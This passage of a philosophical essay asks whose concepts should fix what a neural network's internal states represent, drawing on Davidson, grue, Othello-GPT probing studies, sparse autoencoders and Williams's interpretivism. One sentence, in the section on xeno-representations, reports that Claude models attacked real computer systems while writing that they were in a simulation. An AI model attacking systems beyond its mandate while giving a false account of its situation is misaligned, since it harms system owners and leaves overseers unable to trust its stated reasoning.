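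If Davidson is right, assigning content to a model's representations means translating them into a language we understand, so human concepts are unavoidable. But he allowed that one language may have a predicate with no match in another, a gap we can recognise because so much else translates. He also warned against concluding that all speakers share a single set of concepts. He thought that if we cannot make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

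Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, argues against him by citing the smaller mismatches. Some eighteenth-century chemists spoke of "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off. The term has no translation in the oxygen theory that replaced theirs, although they sometimes used it to refer to oxygen. English speakers can still explain it, because English contains much more than the vocabulary of one chemical theory.

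Sankey also denies that understanding requires translation. Bilingual people do not translate in their heads as they talk, and children learn a first language without an earlier one to translate it into. Researchers might likewise learn a model's category from many examples before anyone found an English phrase for it.

Davidson's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a model has a wholly alien language, but little reason to doubt the smaller differences that are likely to matter in a language model. A model that writes fluent English is not wholly untranslatable, but it may still have categories that are finer than ours or partly overlap with them, or a few that we lack. Researchers can also alter a network's activations, which Davidson's interpreter could not do, and so find that the network uses some distinction before they can translate it.

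### Naming is not understanding

A bolder argument is that human languages can represent anything that any language can. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, defends this against the philosopher Matti Eklund, who thinks we may need languages built very differently from ours to represent some features of reality properly. Suppose angels use the word "flurg". We can introduce a word F and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, if anything. Eklund objects that F would not represent the thing in the same way "flurg" does. Richardson replies that we could also stipulate that F has whatever logical structure makes "flurg" a good representation.

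According to Richardson, we might still lack direct understanding. An angel who hears "flurg" thinks a certain thought. We would know only that the word means whatever it means to angels, and thinking that thought might take mental abilities that people do not have.

Researchers could do the same with a network by letting "F-4071" stand for whatever unit 4071 stands for, which would make that content a one-word category. But if such names counted as basic vocabulary, every unit's content would score 0, and the human standard could not be used to rank them. Defenders of the standard therefore have to restrict the basic vocabulary to concepts that people understand.

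Knowing the words in an explanation is not enough to understand it. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, imagines a child who can play chess and sees a player resign because the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept the explanation uses, such as king and move, but cannot follow it, and tests show that the child never will. Similarly, a model's category might have a plain English definition that nobody could use.

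### What a model's words mean

The public meaning of words gives human concepts firmer support, at least for interpreting what a model writes. Someone who knows only that tungsten is a metal can ask where miners find it, and the question is about tungsten because of how other people use the word. This is an example of externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply externalism to language models. They argue that the words of a model trained only on text may refer to ducks or tungsten, even though the model has had no contact with either, because the text has a history that leads back to the world.

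If the English-speaking community determines what "green" means in a model's output, then "The cup is green" is false of a bluish teacup, whatever category the model used internally. Users need this human standard of truthfulness because they read the output as English.

Davidson's method can also support interpreting a model by its own concepts. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks the friend is more likely to mean something else by "yawl" than to have misidentified the boat. By the same reasoning, a model that consistently calls slightly bluer cups "green" means vert by the word, and its statements are true. This is a sensible way to interpret a friend, but most people who consult a model never see enough of its answers to notice the shift, so they would be misled by statements that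 the interpreter had counted as true.

None of this settles what the model's internal states represent. Chalmers contrasts the plus sign, which means addition because of how a community uses it, with a neuron that represents edges because of its causal connections to edges. Nobody communicates with activation patterns, so no community determines what each pattern does and doesn't represent.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, similarly separates two possible sources of reference. People called James usually have that name because someone gave it to them and others picked it up, and a model can join this chain of communication. A model can also have internal representations that are arranged overall much like other representations of the same things. Researchers have used such similarities to extract bilingual dictionaries without translated examples. Søgaard thinks both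 sources matter, with communication better suited to fixing what names refer to and internal arrangement to fixing what colour words refer to.

Søgaard also points out that an account based purely on external history cannot explain how a network's random starting weights influence what it learns. Two networks could learn from the same text, giving their words the same public history, and still draw the internal line between green and blue in different places. It is unclear whether externalists need to explain such differences.

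A defender of human concepts might reply that training pushes a model's internal states towards human categories, because the model has to predict human words. That may often be true, but researchers would have to check it for each state using correlations and interventions, and could not infer it from what the English word means. Judging a model's honesty requires comparing the public meaning of its words with its internal states, and public meaning therefore supplies only half of that comparison.

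### What interpretation is for

Chalmers defines interpretation as explanation that people can understand. An account in terms that nobody understood would not be an interpretation under this definition, however accurate it was.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn this idea into a formal theory. They hold that a model is interpretable only relative to some user, who might be an expert, a group of people or even another AI. The user has a vocabulary, and the model has to agree with the user about what each word in it means. For example, if enlarging the apple in a picture raises the user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's. Writing *z* for the picture, *g*(*z*) for the altered picture and *c* for the score, the requirement is:

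> if *c*(user, *g*(*z*)) > *c*(user, *z*), then *c*(model, *g*(*z*)) > *c*(model, *z*)

The size of the increase does not matter. Barbiero and colleagues also require that only the shared concepts affect the output. If a model identifies an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change the output. The reasoning must also be short enough to follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

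Interpreting a model by human concepts helps with accountability. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loans, and a rejected applicant demands a reason. The bank has to answer in terms such as income and debt, which the applicant and perhaps a judge can understand. An answer such as "feature F-4071 was too high" would not help them, even if it were correct.

But needing an answer in human terms does not mean that the model represents human concepts. The model may rely on a category that only partly overlaps with debt. An auditor who labelled it "debt", because that was the simplest description in English, would give the applicant a clear but false reason. Using Barbiero and colleagues' conditions, the auditor could detect the mistake by holding income and debt fixed, varying everything else and checking whether the decision changed. If it did, the model would not be interpretable for that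 applicant, so the theory allows for a model that does not match human concepts.

The purpose of interpretation is a good reason to report results in human terms wherever possible. But it justifies preferring one interpretation over another only when both fit all the evidence, including the results of interventions. If Williams is right about convention, there may then be no further fact to get wrong, so we may as well choose the interpretation that people can use.

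### Is the standard chauvinistic?

Measuring everything by our own concepts can seem self-important. A review of Eklund's *Alien Structure* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him asking whether it wouldn't be a miracle if every possible language were among those we find familiar. Edward recounts a related argument by the philosopher Thomas Nagel that people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old cannot conceive of some things that we can, and that there could be beings as far ahead of us as we are of them.

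Both arguments count against the claim that nothing lies beyond human concepts. A defender of the human standard can give up that claim and treat human vocabulary as only a unit of measurement, just as people measure in feet without thinking that feet are part of the structure of the universe. But the comparison is misleading. Switching from "green" to "grue" changed which category was simpler, while converting feet to metres never changes which of two things is longer. Unfamiliar categories look contrived by a human standard, so an interpreter who relies on it will tend to record a model's use of them as mistakes.

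The harm from this bias depends on the amount of evidence. At 3 points for each misfit, three teacups did not outweigh the 12 connectives that vert needs in English, but five would. With enough data, the interpreter will reach the right category if that category has an English definition. The bias lasts longer when the category has no such definition, or when researchers gather little evidence about it because they search mainly for concepts they already have.

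### Two words for blue

Human languages do not even agree among themselves. Russian has no single basic word for blue. It has *siniy* for darker blues and *goluboy* for lighter ones. Suppose that a pattern in a network has responded to every dark blue object so far, and that nobody has yet shown the network a light blue one. The pattern might stand for blue or only for dark blue. Treating *siniy* as exactly "blue and dark", the connective counts are:

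| What the pattern stands for | Counting in English | Counting in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, dark or light | 0 | 1 |
| Dark blue only | 1 | 0 |

An interpreter counting in English would choose blue, and one counting in Russian would choose dark blue. Showing the model a light blue picture would provide further evidence, but as with grue, either interpreter could treat a response that conflicted with their choice as an error.

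The difference is only one connective, since each language can easily define the other's words. Pooling the vocabularies of all human languages would give both categories a score of 0, leaving them tied. Pooling would also let in every piece of jargon, including "grue" itself. Williams doubts that an occasional word like this does any harm. English has no similar words for most other things, so taking "green" to mean grue would fit badly with the rest of what people say. An interpreter could also leave "grue" off the list.

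A more promising reply is to count every concept people can readily learn. An English speaker can pick up *siniy* from a few paint samples, so English and Russian speakers would share a standard. But people differ in what they can learn. After years of practice, a radiologist recognises patterns in an X-ray that the patient cannot see.

Barbiero and colleagues can accept such differences because they define interpretability separately for each user. A hospital can reasonably give a radiologist and a patient different explanations of the same scan. Letting the user determine what a network's internal state represents is much less reasonable. The state's content could then change when a Russian-speaking auditor replaced an English-speaking one, even though the network had not changed.

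## The case for the model's own concepts

What a network's states represent should not depend on who audits it. One way to guarantee this is to take the basic categories from the network itself. A category is basic if the network encodes it and computes with it, and other categories are less natural the more work it takes to build them from the basic ones.

The main argument for using the model's own concepts is that an interpretation should explain what the network does. The network's response to an unfamiliar input depends on the distinctions encoded in its weights, whether or not people or physicists would draw the same ones. Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because people had used "green" in so many past generalisations. A trained network's distinctions have a similar record, because training strengthens those that improve its predictions.

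The standard also handles the grue problem without appealing to physics or to English. Suppose an image network receives only pixels, so nothing inside it tracks when anyone first examined an object. If one of its patterns responds to green things, we can interpret the pattern as green without adding to the network's vocabulary. To interpret it as grue, we would have to add "examined before *t*". Someone who grew up speaking the grue language would find "grue" simpler, but only because of their own language, not because of anything in the network.

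### A network that learned Othello

The best evidence that a network's simple categories can differ from ours comes from the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change many squares.

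Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the model learned to predict a legal next move. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because a second model, trained without the quarter of possible games that begin with one of the four opening moves, still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time.

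The researchers then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. On an untrained network they were wrong on about 27%, so training the model seemed to have added little. But nonlinear probes, which are small networks with a hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

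To check that the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves it predicted and any legal moves it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the adjustment.

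### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same trained model but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes now worked almost perfectly.

| Probe | Best accuracy | Average errors after changing a disc's colour |
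|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% | – |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% | 0.10 |

Without any intervention, the average in the last column would be 2.72. The new intervention was also much simpler. The researchers added one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, such as the "mine" direction for a given square, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which led to an average of only 0.02 errors.

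A little algebra shows why linear probes for colour did so badly. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *p* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when *c* and *p* match, so if *m* is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours":

> *m* = *c* × *p*, and therefore *c* = *m* × *p*

Suppose the network stores *m* and *p*. A linear probe for colour then needs numbers *a*, *b* and *k* that make *am* + *bp* + *k* positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A disc is black when *m* and *p* are both +1 or both −1, and adding the inequalities for these two cases gives 2*k* > 0. A disc is white when *m* and *p* differ, and adding the inequalities for those two cases gives 2*k* < 0. No value of *k* satisfies both, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour, though a nonlinear probe can by multiplying *m* and *p*.

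By the same algebra, if the network had stored colour and whose turn it was, linear probes would have found colour and failed on "mine". Their success on "mine" is therefore evidence about how this network stores the board.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that deciding whether a move is legal only requires knowing which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. Training would therefore favour "mine". Linear probes for "mine" succeeded even on a single-layer version of the network.

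### Which category looks like grue?

"Mine" and "black" are each easy to define using the other, as long as one knows whose turn it is:

> mine: (black **and** black is to move) **or** (white **and** white is to move)
>
> black: (mine **and** black is to move) **or** (yours **and** white is to move)

Defining "mine" in terms of colour takes three logical connectives, and so does defining "black" in terms of "mine". If colour is basic, "mine" looks like a relative of grue because it covers black discs at some times and white ones at others, so a disc that nobody touches is mine on one turn and yours on the next. If "mine" is basic, then "black" is the concept that switches, covering my discs on some turns and yours on others.

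The network may represent disc colour in a complicated code or "mine" in a simple one, and the evidence fits both interpretations about equally well. Both predict the board with at least 98% accuracy, and interventions based on either leave about 0.1 errors per position. Someone who prefers the interpretation that needs the fewest logical connectives when written in terms of disc colours would choose the first.

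The way the network computes supports describing a square as "mine" rather than by its colour. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a later layer can pick up "mine" in one step but needs extra computation to get colour. The interventions also support this description. Adding the "mine" direction for a square makes the model treat the square as belonging to the player about to move, which means black on black's turn and white on white's.

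Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem sensible labels to a person looking at the board. They also imagine a network that calculates gravity, with a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance. But the law of gravity uses the square of the distance, so we could also call it a linear representation of squared distance.

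The Othello result is strong evidence that researchers can mistake a simple representation for a complicated one by starting from the wrong categories. It is only weak evidence for concepts that humans can't grasp, because "mine" is an ordinary English word and anyone who keeps track of the turns can translate between the two schemes. A defender of human concepts could reasonably reply that the researchers only needed to choose a better human concept.

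### Later tests of the Othello result

In the most careful recheck so far, *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how accurately one could guess an Othello board without the network. Guessing from who played where, as if no disc ever flipped, was right on about 80% of squares. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, so it gave no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. A nonlinear probe for colour reached 89%, a little under half of the possible improvement over the guess. The linear probe for "mine" reached 98.6%, or 92% of the possible improvement. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original researchers had, so the scores are probably underestimates.

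The result also doesn't seem to depend on one kind of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features.

However, the network's representation of the board does not fully explain how it chooses moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier studies found that the network first updates this representation and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues noticed that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. Changing the board representation in late positions still changed the network's predictions as expected, which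 shows that it used the board too.

### Xeno-representations

If networks can make simple use of categories that researchers did not think to look for, some of those categories might have no human equivalent at all. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call such cases xeno-representations. They define three sets:

- *M* contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses.
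- *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts.
- *X* is the rest of *M*, and its members are the xeno-representations.

Human concepts that the model lacks are outside all three sets. "Mine" belongs to *H*, even though the first researchers to study the Othello network missed it.

The proposal's most useful idea is to separate finding a representation from saying what it means. Researchers might know where in a network a pattern occurs, which inputs activate it and what happens when they strengthen or suppress it, but still be unable to put its content into words. Pierucci and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers first look for a structure that recurs across many inputs, then test whether changing it has specific and repeatable effects, and only then ask whether anyone can describe it. They recommend comparing each intervention with random changes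 of the same size, and testing the effects on fresh data so that a chance pattern from a large search doesn't count as a discovery.

This order suits a standard based on the model's own concepts, because a category can qualify for the basic vocabulary before anyone has named it. It also reduces the bias of searching only for concepts we already have.

It is hard to show that a representation belongs to *X* and not merely to the part of *H* that nobody has worked out yet. Pierucci and colleagues would count a structure's stability as a sign of a xeno-representation if people's attempts to label the structure vary or fail. But the labels might also vary because the researchers have lumped several ordinary features together or haven't found the right idea. Someone who had studied the Othello network with only "black" and "white" in mind might have found a stable, causally important pattern that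 seemed to resist description, even though describing it correctly took only one new idea.

Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Something that overturns an expectation" comes close to describing all four, but they suggest that a model might group them by something more exact. They also discuss cases in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems while writing that they were in a simulation, to show that a model's stated reasoning can be a poor guide to its internal states. They say they are not offering these cases as evidence of a xeno-representation.

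### Counting properties

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that the space of possible distinctions is larger than the space of human descriptions. A property of a network's internal states can be any set of those states, such as all the states in which a certain activation is above 2. A description is a finite string of symbols. There are infinitely many finite strings, but one can put them in a numbered list, with the shortest first. If a network has infinitely many possible states, a theorem of Georg Cantor implies that no numbered list can include every set of them, so some properties have no finite description.

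Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many states. The argument then depends on the length of descriptions. A network with *N* possible states has 2^*N* properties, because each property either includes or excludes each state. For instance, ten on-off units have 2^10 = 1,024 states and therefore 2^1,024 properties, which is more than 10^308. An alphabet of 100 characters gives only about 10^200 strings of up to 100 characters. So nearly all the properties of this tiny network take more than 100 characters to describe.

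The mathematics is correct but shows very little about what models represent, because the same counting applies to a panel of ten light switches, which represents nothing. Almost all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that make no difference to anything. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that whether trained models use any indescribable distinctions is an empirical question.

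The infinite version of the argument also probably does not apply to real networks. If a real network computes a distinction, its program and weights are a finite description of how it does so, so no real network computes a property that no finite string can describe. The finite version is more relevant, because a description made of billions of weights would be useless to a person. But we would still need evidence that some category a model uses cannot be described much more briefly. The number of possible categories is not evidence of this, because training selects a tiny and far from random subset of them.

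### What are the model's own units?

The model's own standard faces a more serious difficulty, because a network does not come with a list of its basic categories. We need that list to count the connectives required to define a concept in the model's vocabulary. If several lists are equally good, we face Goodman's problem again, since how simple a concept is depends on which list we choose.

Suppose one layer passes two numbers, *x* and *y*, to the next. We could pass their sum *s* and their difference *d* instead, and change the next layer's weights to compensate. The network's output would be the same, since *x* is half of *s* + *d* and *y* is half of *s* − *d*. We can define each pair from the other, just as we can define green and blue from grue and bleen. So if the next layer only takes weighted sums, nothing in the computation makes *x* and *y* the real units rather than *s* and *d*.

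Neurons break this symmetry, because each one applies a further operation to its own number. Often the operation replaces negative numbers with 0. If *x* is 3 and *y* is −3, this gives 3 and 0. Applying the operation to *s* and *d* instead, which are 0 and 6, changes neither, so converting back gives 3 and −3. The result depends on which numbers the operation applies to, and the network's design determines which those are. Neurons are therefore a natural first candidate for the model's own units.

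Interpretability researchers largely gave up on neurons, however, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were meant to recover the real units from this mixture. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random starting weights. They trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model and varied only those weights. In one case, with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, runs shared only 30% of their features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists this instability among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

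Menon and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of simple artificial languages. Pierucci and colleagues report that the features Menon's team found could match a recognisable property of the input yet have little effect on what the model did. The features also depended strongly on assumptions built into the training method. Such features may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

This instability affects eligibility. Suppose one run produces a single feature for blue, while another run on the same model produces separate features for dark blue and light blue. "Blue" is basic in the first dictionary but must be defined as "dark blue or light blue" in the second. Retraining the autoencoder could then change the verdict about a state's content, just as replacing an English-speaking auditor with a Russian-speaking one could.

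Neurons at least belong to the network and do not change when someone retrains an analysis tool. But judging whether a neuron responds to one thing or several requires human concepts, and neurons are unlikely to be the only units. The "mine" directions in the Othello network are spread over many of the 512 activations that pass between layers, and the argument about sums and differences applies to those activations.

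Researchers have not settled what the units are, even in Othello. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) compared three ways of dividing up the same information.

| Basic units | How they represent "D4 is mine" |
|---|---|
| 192 directions, one for each square in each of its three states | One direction |
| 64 squares and three states | "D4" combined with "mine" |
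| Eight rows, eight columns and three states | "Row 4", "column D" and "mine" combined |

All three reach about 99% accuracy, and interventions based on any of them leave almost no errors. But a category that is simple in one set of units can be complex in another. With the first set, "the player to move has a disc in row 4" takes seven "or"s to join the eight squares in the row. With the third set, it means only that some square is in row 4 and is mine.

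The second scheme needs only 58% as many numbers as the first, which is a reason to prefer it. It also captures some structure that the network seems to have. About 60% of the squares with the most similar codes were next to each other on the board, much more than in two control tests. Lee and colleagues show that researchers can describe the network's directions in this way, but they do not claim that the network itself represents squares and states separately.

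Defenders of the model's own concepts can admit that no single list of them is correct. Under all three schemes, "mine" is easier for the network to use than "black", and grue-like categories would be complicated. The standard can therefore rule out many bad interpretations, but it cannot yet choose between close rivals, where it would be most useful.

### Information, use and error

Researchers can make some progress without a list of units by asking whether the network represents each proposed category at all. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion for this, as Chalmers reports it, requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent, in addition to meeting the principles of information and use.

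The Othello network meets all three conditions for "mine". Linear probes can read the category from its activations, and changing the activations changes the predicted moves. The interventions can also make its internal state misrepresent the board, which causes wrong predictions. When researchers add the "mine" direction for a square that holds an opponent's disc, the network predicts moves that would be legal if the disc belonged to the player to move.

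Chalmers thinks the third condition serves more to test whether a theory of representation is adequate than to determine what a state represents. The model's own standard could easily fail this test. If whatever a pattern responds to counts as one of the model's basic categories, we can always take the pattern to stand for exactly that. The Golden Gate unit would then stand for the Golden Gate Bridge plus whichever other bridges have set it off, and the model could never misclassify anything. Interpreters who rely on human concepts tend to count unfamiliar categories as mistakes, but one who defers completely to the model would count real mistakes as unfamiliar categories.

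To allow for the model being wrong, an interpreter has to look at both what activates a pattern and how the rest of the network uses it. In the Othello model, later layers use the "mine" pattern to compute which moves are legal, which gives the right answer only if the pattern tracks who owns the disc. When the pattern is active for an opponent's disc, the later layers still process the disc as the player's own, so we have good reason to call the activation a mistake.

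The bluish teacup is a harder case. Suppose the network's colour pattern has the boundary of "vert". If the network uses the pattern only to predict when people will write "green", it will make bad predictions for bluish cups, which is a reason to say that the pattern stands for green and is slightly off. If the network instead uses the pattern to match paints, and matches them correctly, vert is the better interpretation. The boundary is the same in both cases, so to determine what a model's states represent, we need to know what the model uses them for as well as which distinctions it draws.

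## Naturalness fixed by rational use or shared purposes

Some philosophers base a theory of content on differences in what a system does, such as whether it predicts people's colour words or matches paints. They ask which interpretation makes sense of what the system does and expect the best categories to follow from the answer, rather than starting with a favoured vocabulary from physics, English or the network.

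### Making Sally rational

*The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021), which summarizes a 2020 book with the same title, starts with a thermostat containing a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The thermostat works properly only if particular temperatures cause particular amounts of bending, so each amount of bending represents a temperature. Williams explains perception in roughly the same way. A perceptual state represents a round red thing if its function is to respond to round red things.

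Beliefs need a different account. Suppose Sally believes, on good evidence, that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and then it falls. Her mind worked well, but her belief was not a response to the fact it represents, because there was no such fact. Williams therefore adds facts about which beliefs a person's evidence justifies, and which actions her beliefs and desires justify. On this account, the correct interpretation of Sally's inner states is the one that makes her most rational.

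In his review of Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Pautz gives the example of Sally, who steps out of the path of a rock thrown by an enemy. The obvious interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming and wants it to miss her. A perverse one is that she believes the rock is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will magically make it turn round. Both interpretations explain why she moved. Even on the perverse one, her action fits her beliefs and desires, which is part of what Williams calls structural rationality. But she would lack substantive rationality, or responsiveness to reasons, because she can see the rock coming and has no reason to believe in the magic or to want the pain.

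### From good explanations to natural categories

Shuffled interpretations are harder to exclude because they preserve the conditions under which each whole thought is true. Williams (2021) explains in *Reply to Critics* how the theory deals with them. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do.

1. The functions of her perceptual states determine what evidence she has.
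2. She looks for a good explanation of that evidence. A good explanation predicts the data, is as simple as possible, and uses properties that are fit to explain things, which Williams calls potent.
3. If her concept stands for red, her conclusion is a reasonable explanation of what she saw.
4. If her concept stands for a shuffled counterpart of red, her conclusion is true in exactly the same situations, but it uses a property that is not fit to explain anything.
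5. The shuffled interpretation therefore makes her reasoning worse, so it is incorrect.

Williams derives the preference for natural categories from what it is rational to infer, much as Weatherson thinks Lewis did, although Lewis's eligibility is usually understood as a separate tie-breaker. The derivation can also favour categories that don't count as natural in physics. *Normative Reference Magnets* uses the theory to explain why the concept of moral wrongness seems to keep its reference when moral opinions differ. Roughly, a concept stands for wrongness if judging that an act falls under it leads a person to blame whoever did it, so wrongness doesn't need a short definition in terms of particles to be what the concept refers to.

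However, the second step still relies on a standard of naturalness. Williams treats potency as a fixed quality of properties and gives naturalness as an example of such a quality, so the theory of good reasoning again draws on the world's own divisions. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary used to measure it, as "grue" showed. Pautz notes that Williams, in explaining how public words get their meanings, measures simplicity in the basic terms of the speaker's own inner language. The theory therefore needs both the world's categories and the thinker's own.

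### A demon with a tennis racquet

The philosopher Imogen Dickie doubts that this account works when appearances mislead. As Williams reports the objection, Sally again sees red balls turning upwards, but this time because a demon hits them whenever it feels like it. The balls' colour doesn't explain their movement, so red seems no more potent than its shuffled counterpart, and assigning red to Sally's concept no longer makes her more rational. If her other concepts were in the same position, the theory would leave her without determinate reference. Yet Dickie thinks Sally is clearly thinking about the ball she is following with her eyes.

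Williams replies that Sally is reasoning well from misleading data. Her explanation is false but still a good one, which a shuffled explanation would not be. This reply requires red to be potent even where it has no effect. Williams defends that requirement with an account of justification from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a properly working system that aims at truth and reliably reaches it in normal circumstances. Williams then says that every potent property explains something in a normal world, so the demon's world is abnormal even for someone who has always lived there.

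The reply is consistent, but it makes reference depend on which worlds are normal. That would be hard to decide for a network trained entirely on artificial data, because the artificial world might be the only one it had encountered.

### Which kind of rationality?

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, argues that Williams uses more resources than necessary, since perception already has content and concepts could inherit theirs from it. Williams worries that perception and action concern only a limited region around a person, so an interpreter could scramble the contents of thoughts about everything outside this "bubble". Suppose Sally's bubble extends 100 metres. Chalmers replies that if perception gives her the concept of being one metre apart, she can combine many such distances to think about something 200 metres away.

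Williams doubts that the function of perception can supply even that concept. Let S be the relation of being one metre apart, and let *f* be a one-to-one shuffle of all objects. We can define a shuffled relation S′ so that:

> *x* S *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) S′ *f*(*y*)

Whenever two things stand in S, their counterparts stand in S′, and vice versa. A perceptual state that has the function of responding when some pair stands in S therefore seems also to have the function of responding when some pair stands in S′. We would need a finer account of causes or functions to tell the two apart. Williams allows that a causal theory of reference might help.

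Chalmers and Williams also disagree about which kinds of rationality determine content. Chalmers finds it easy to imagine an agent with no morals, only slightly harder to imagine one that learns from experience in the wrong way, and much harder to imagine one that rejects the simplest deductions. He takes this as evidence that deduction and means-end reasoning matter far more to content than induction does. But Williams needs good inductive reasoning to exclude shuffled interpretations. If a network generalised in a strange way, Williams's interpreter would have some reason to look for contents that made the generalisation less strange, whereas Chalmers could simply say that the network generalises badly.

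Chalmers prefers inferentialism, the view that a symbol's content depends on its role in inference. For example, a symbol means "and" if the thinker uses it to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". This works well for logical words, but inferentialists must also say which inferences determine the content of other words, which Chalmers admits is difficult. Williams knows of no way to specify these inferences for "cat" or "carburettor", let alone for the concepts of octopuses or aliens.

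### An agent that doesn't think like Sally

Williams acknowledges that the familiar results depend on assumptions about human minds. Theories of justification are about people, and they often assume that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. To make similar predictions about an alien, we would need to know how its mind is organised and what is rational for it, or have a theory of rationality that makes no such assumptions. Williams says we don't currently have either.

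Williams originally required a believer to have a separate inner state for each of its core beliefs. This excluded Blockhead, an imaginary robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in a huge table. Pautz (2021) objects that the requirement excludes too much. He imagines an early human and a twin who has the same experiences and dispositions, but whose brain is a network that cannot be divided into one state per belief. When the twin sees a tomato and reaches for it, the twin surely believes that something red and round is there.

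Williams accepted the point and revised the theory so that an interpreter assigns contents to word-like parts if the thinker uses something like sentences, or to map-like structures if it uses something like maps. The interpreter chooses the most detailed format that suits that kind of thinker, then looks for the most rational interpretation in that format. Williams wants the theory to cover octopuses, groups and future AI. But the interpreter has to know how the system is organised before looking for the most rational interpretation, and researchers have not settled on the basic units even of the Othello network.

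Pautz also argues that hidden differences should not change what someone believes. Suppose Sally's inner symbols for "red" and "green" swap places for ten seconds, while her experiences, speech and dispositions stay the same. Williams's theory may imply that she briefly believes grass is red, because it interprets each symbol by its role in her life as a whole. Pautz thinks her beliefs clearly stay the same. Williams answers that something with all of Sally's experiences and behaviour would still lack her beliefs if it ran on a giant look-up table.

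Both judgements could be right, since a system's hidden organisation might determine whether it has beliefs even if some hidden changes would not alter them. The dispute matters for interpretability because, if hidden facts made no difference to a model's beliefs, any belief found by examining its activations would also show in its behaviour under some circumstances.

Pautz would also give conscious experience a larger role. On this view, how things look to Sally gives her a reason to believe that a tomato is there, whatever the function of her brain state. Williams denies that an exact copy of Sally formed by chance would have such reasons, because none of its states would have a function. Williams's version is easier to apply to a network, because training plausibly gives the network's states functions, while there is no agreed test for whether it has experiences.

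Williams holds that words get their contents from thoughts, but a language model starts with text, which raises the question of whether the same order of explanation applies to it. Pautz thinks that some thoughts depend on language, such as the belief that a heap contains exactly 6,483,074 grains of sand. Williams disagrees, and imagines someone without language who shuts a gate after exactly eleven sheep have entered the pen. Williams argues that such a person could keep track of millions with a vastly better memory.

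Williams also sketches a version of the theory in which accepting a public sentence is a form of belief, so that public words serve as concepts. This version would suit language models better. However, Williams thinks that when two people share a public word, an interpreter has some reason to assign them the same concept. If the same applies to models, an interpreter would have some reason to interpret their words by human categories.

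So maximising rationality can exclude perverse and shuffled interpretations, but it is less useful when a model's habits of inference differ from ours. Suppose a network makes forecasts using a category that looks contrived to people. Generalising about it may be unreasonable by human standards, so an interpreter would look for a more familiar category. But if the category has predicted well in the network's own data, generalising about it might be reasonable by a standard designed for the network. To choose between these standards, we already need some view about which categories are good for generalising, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the theory.

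### Lucie's credit score

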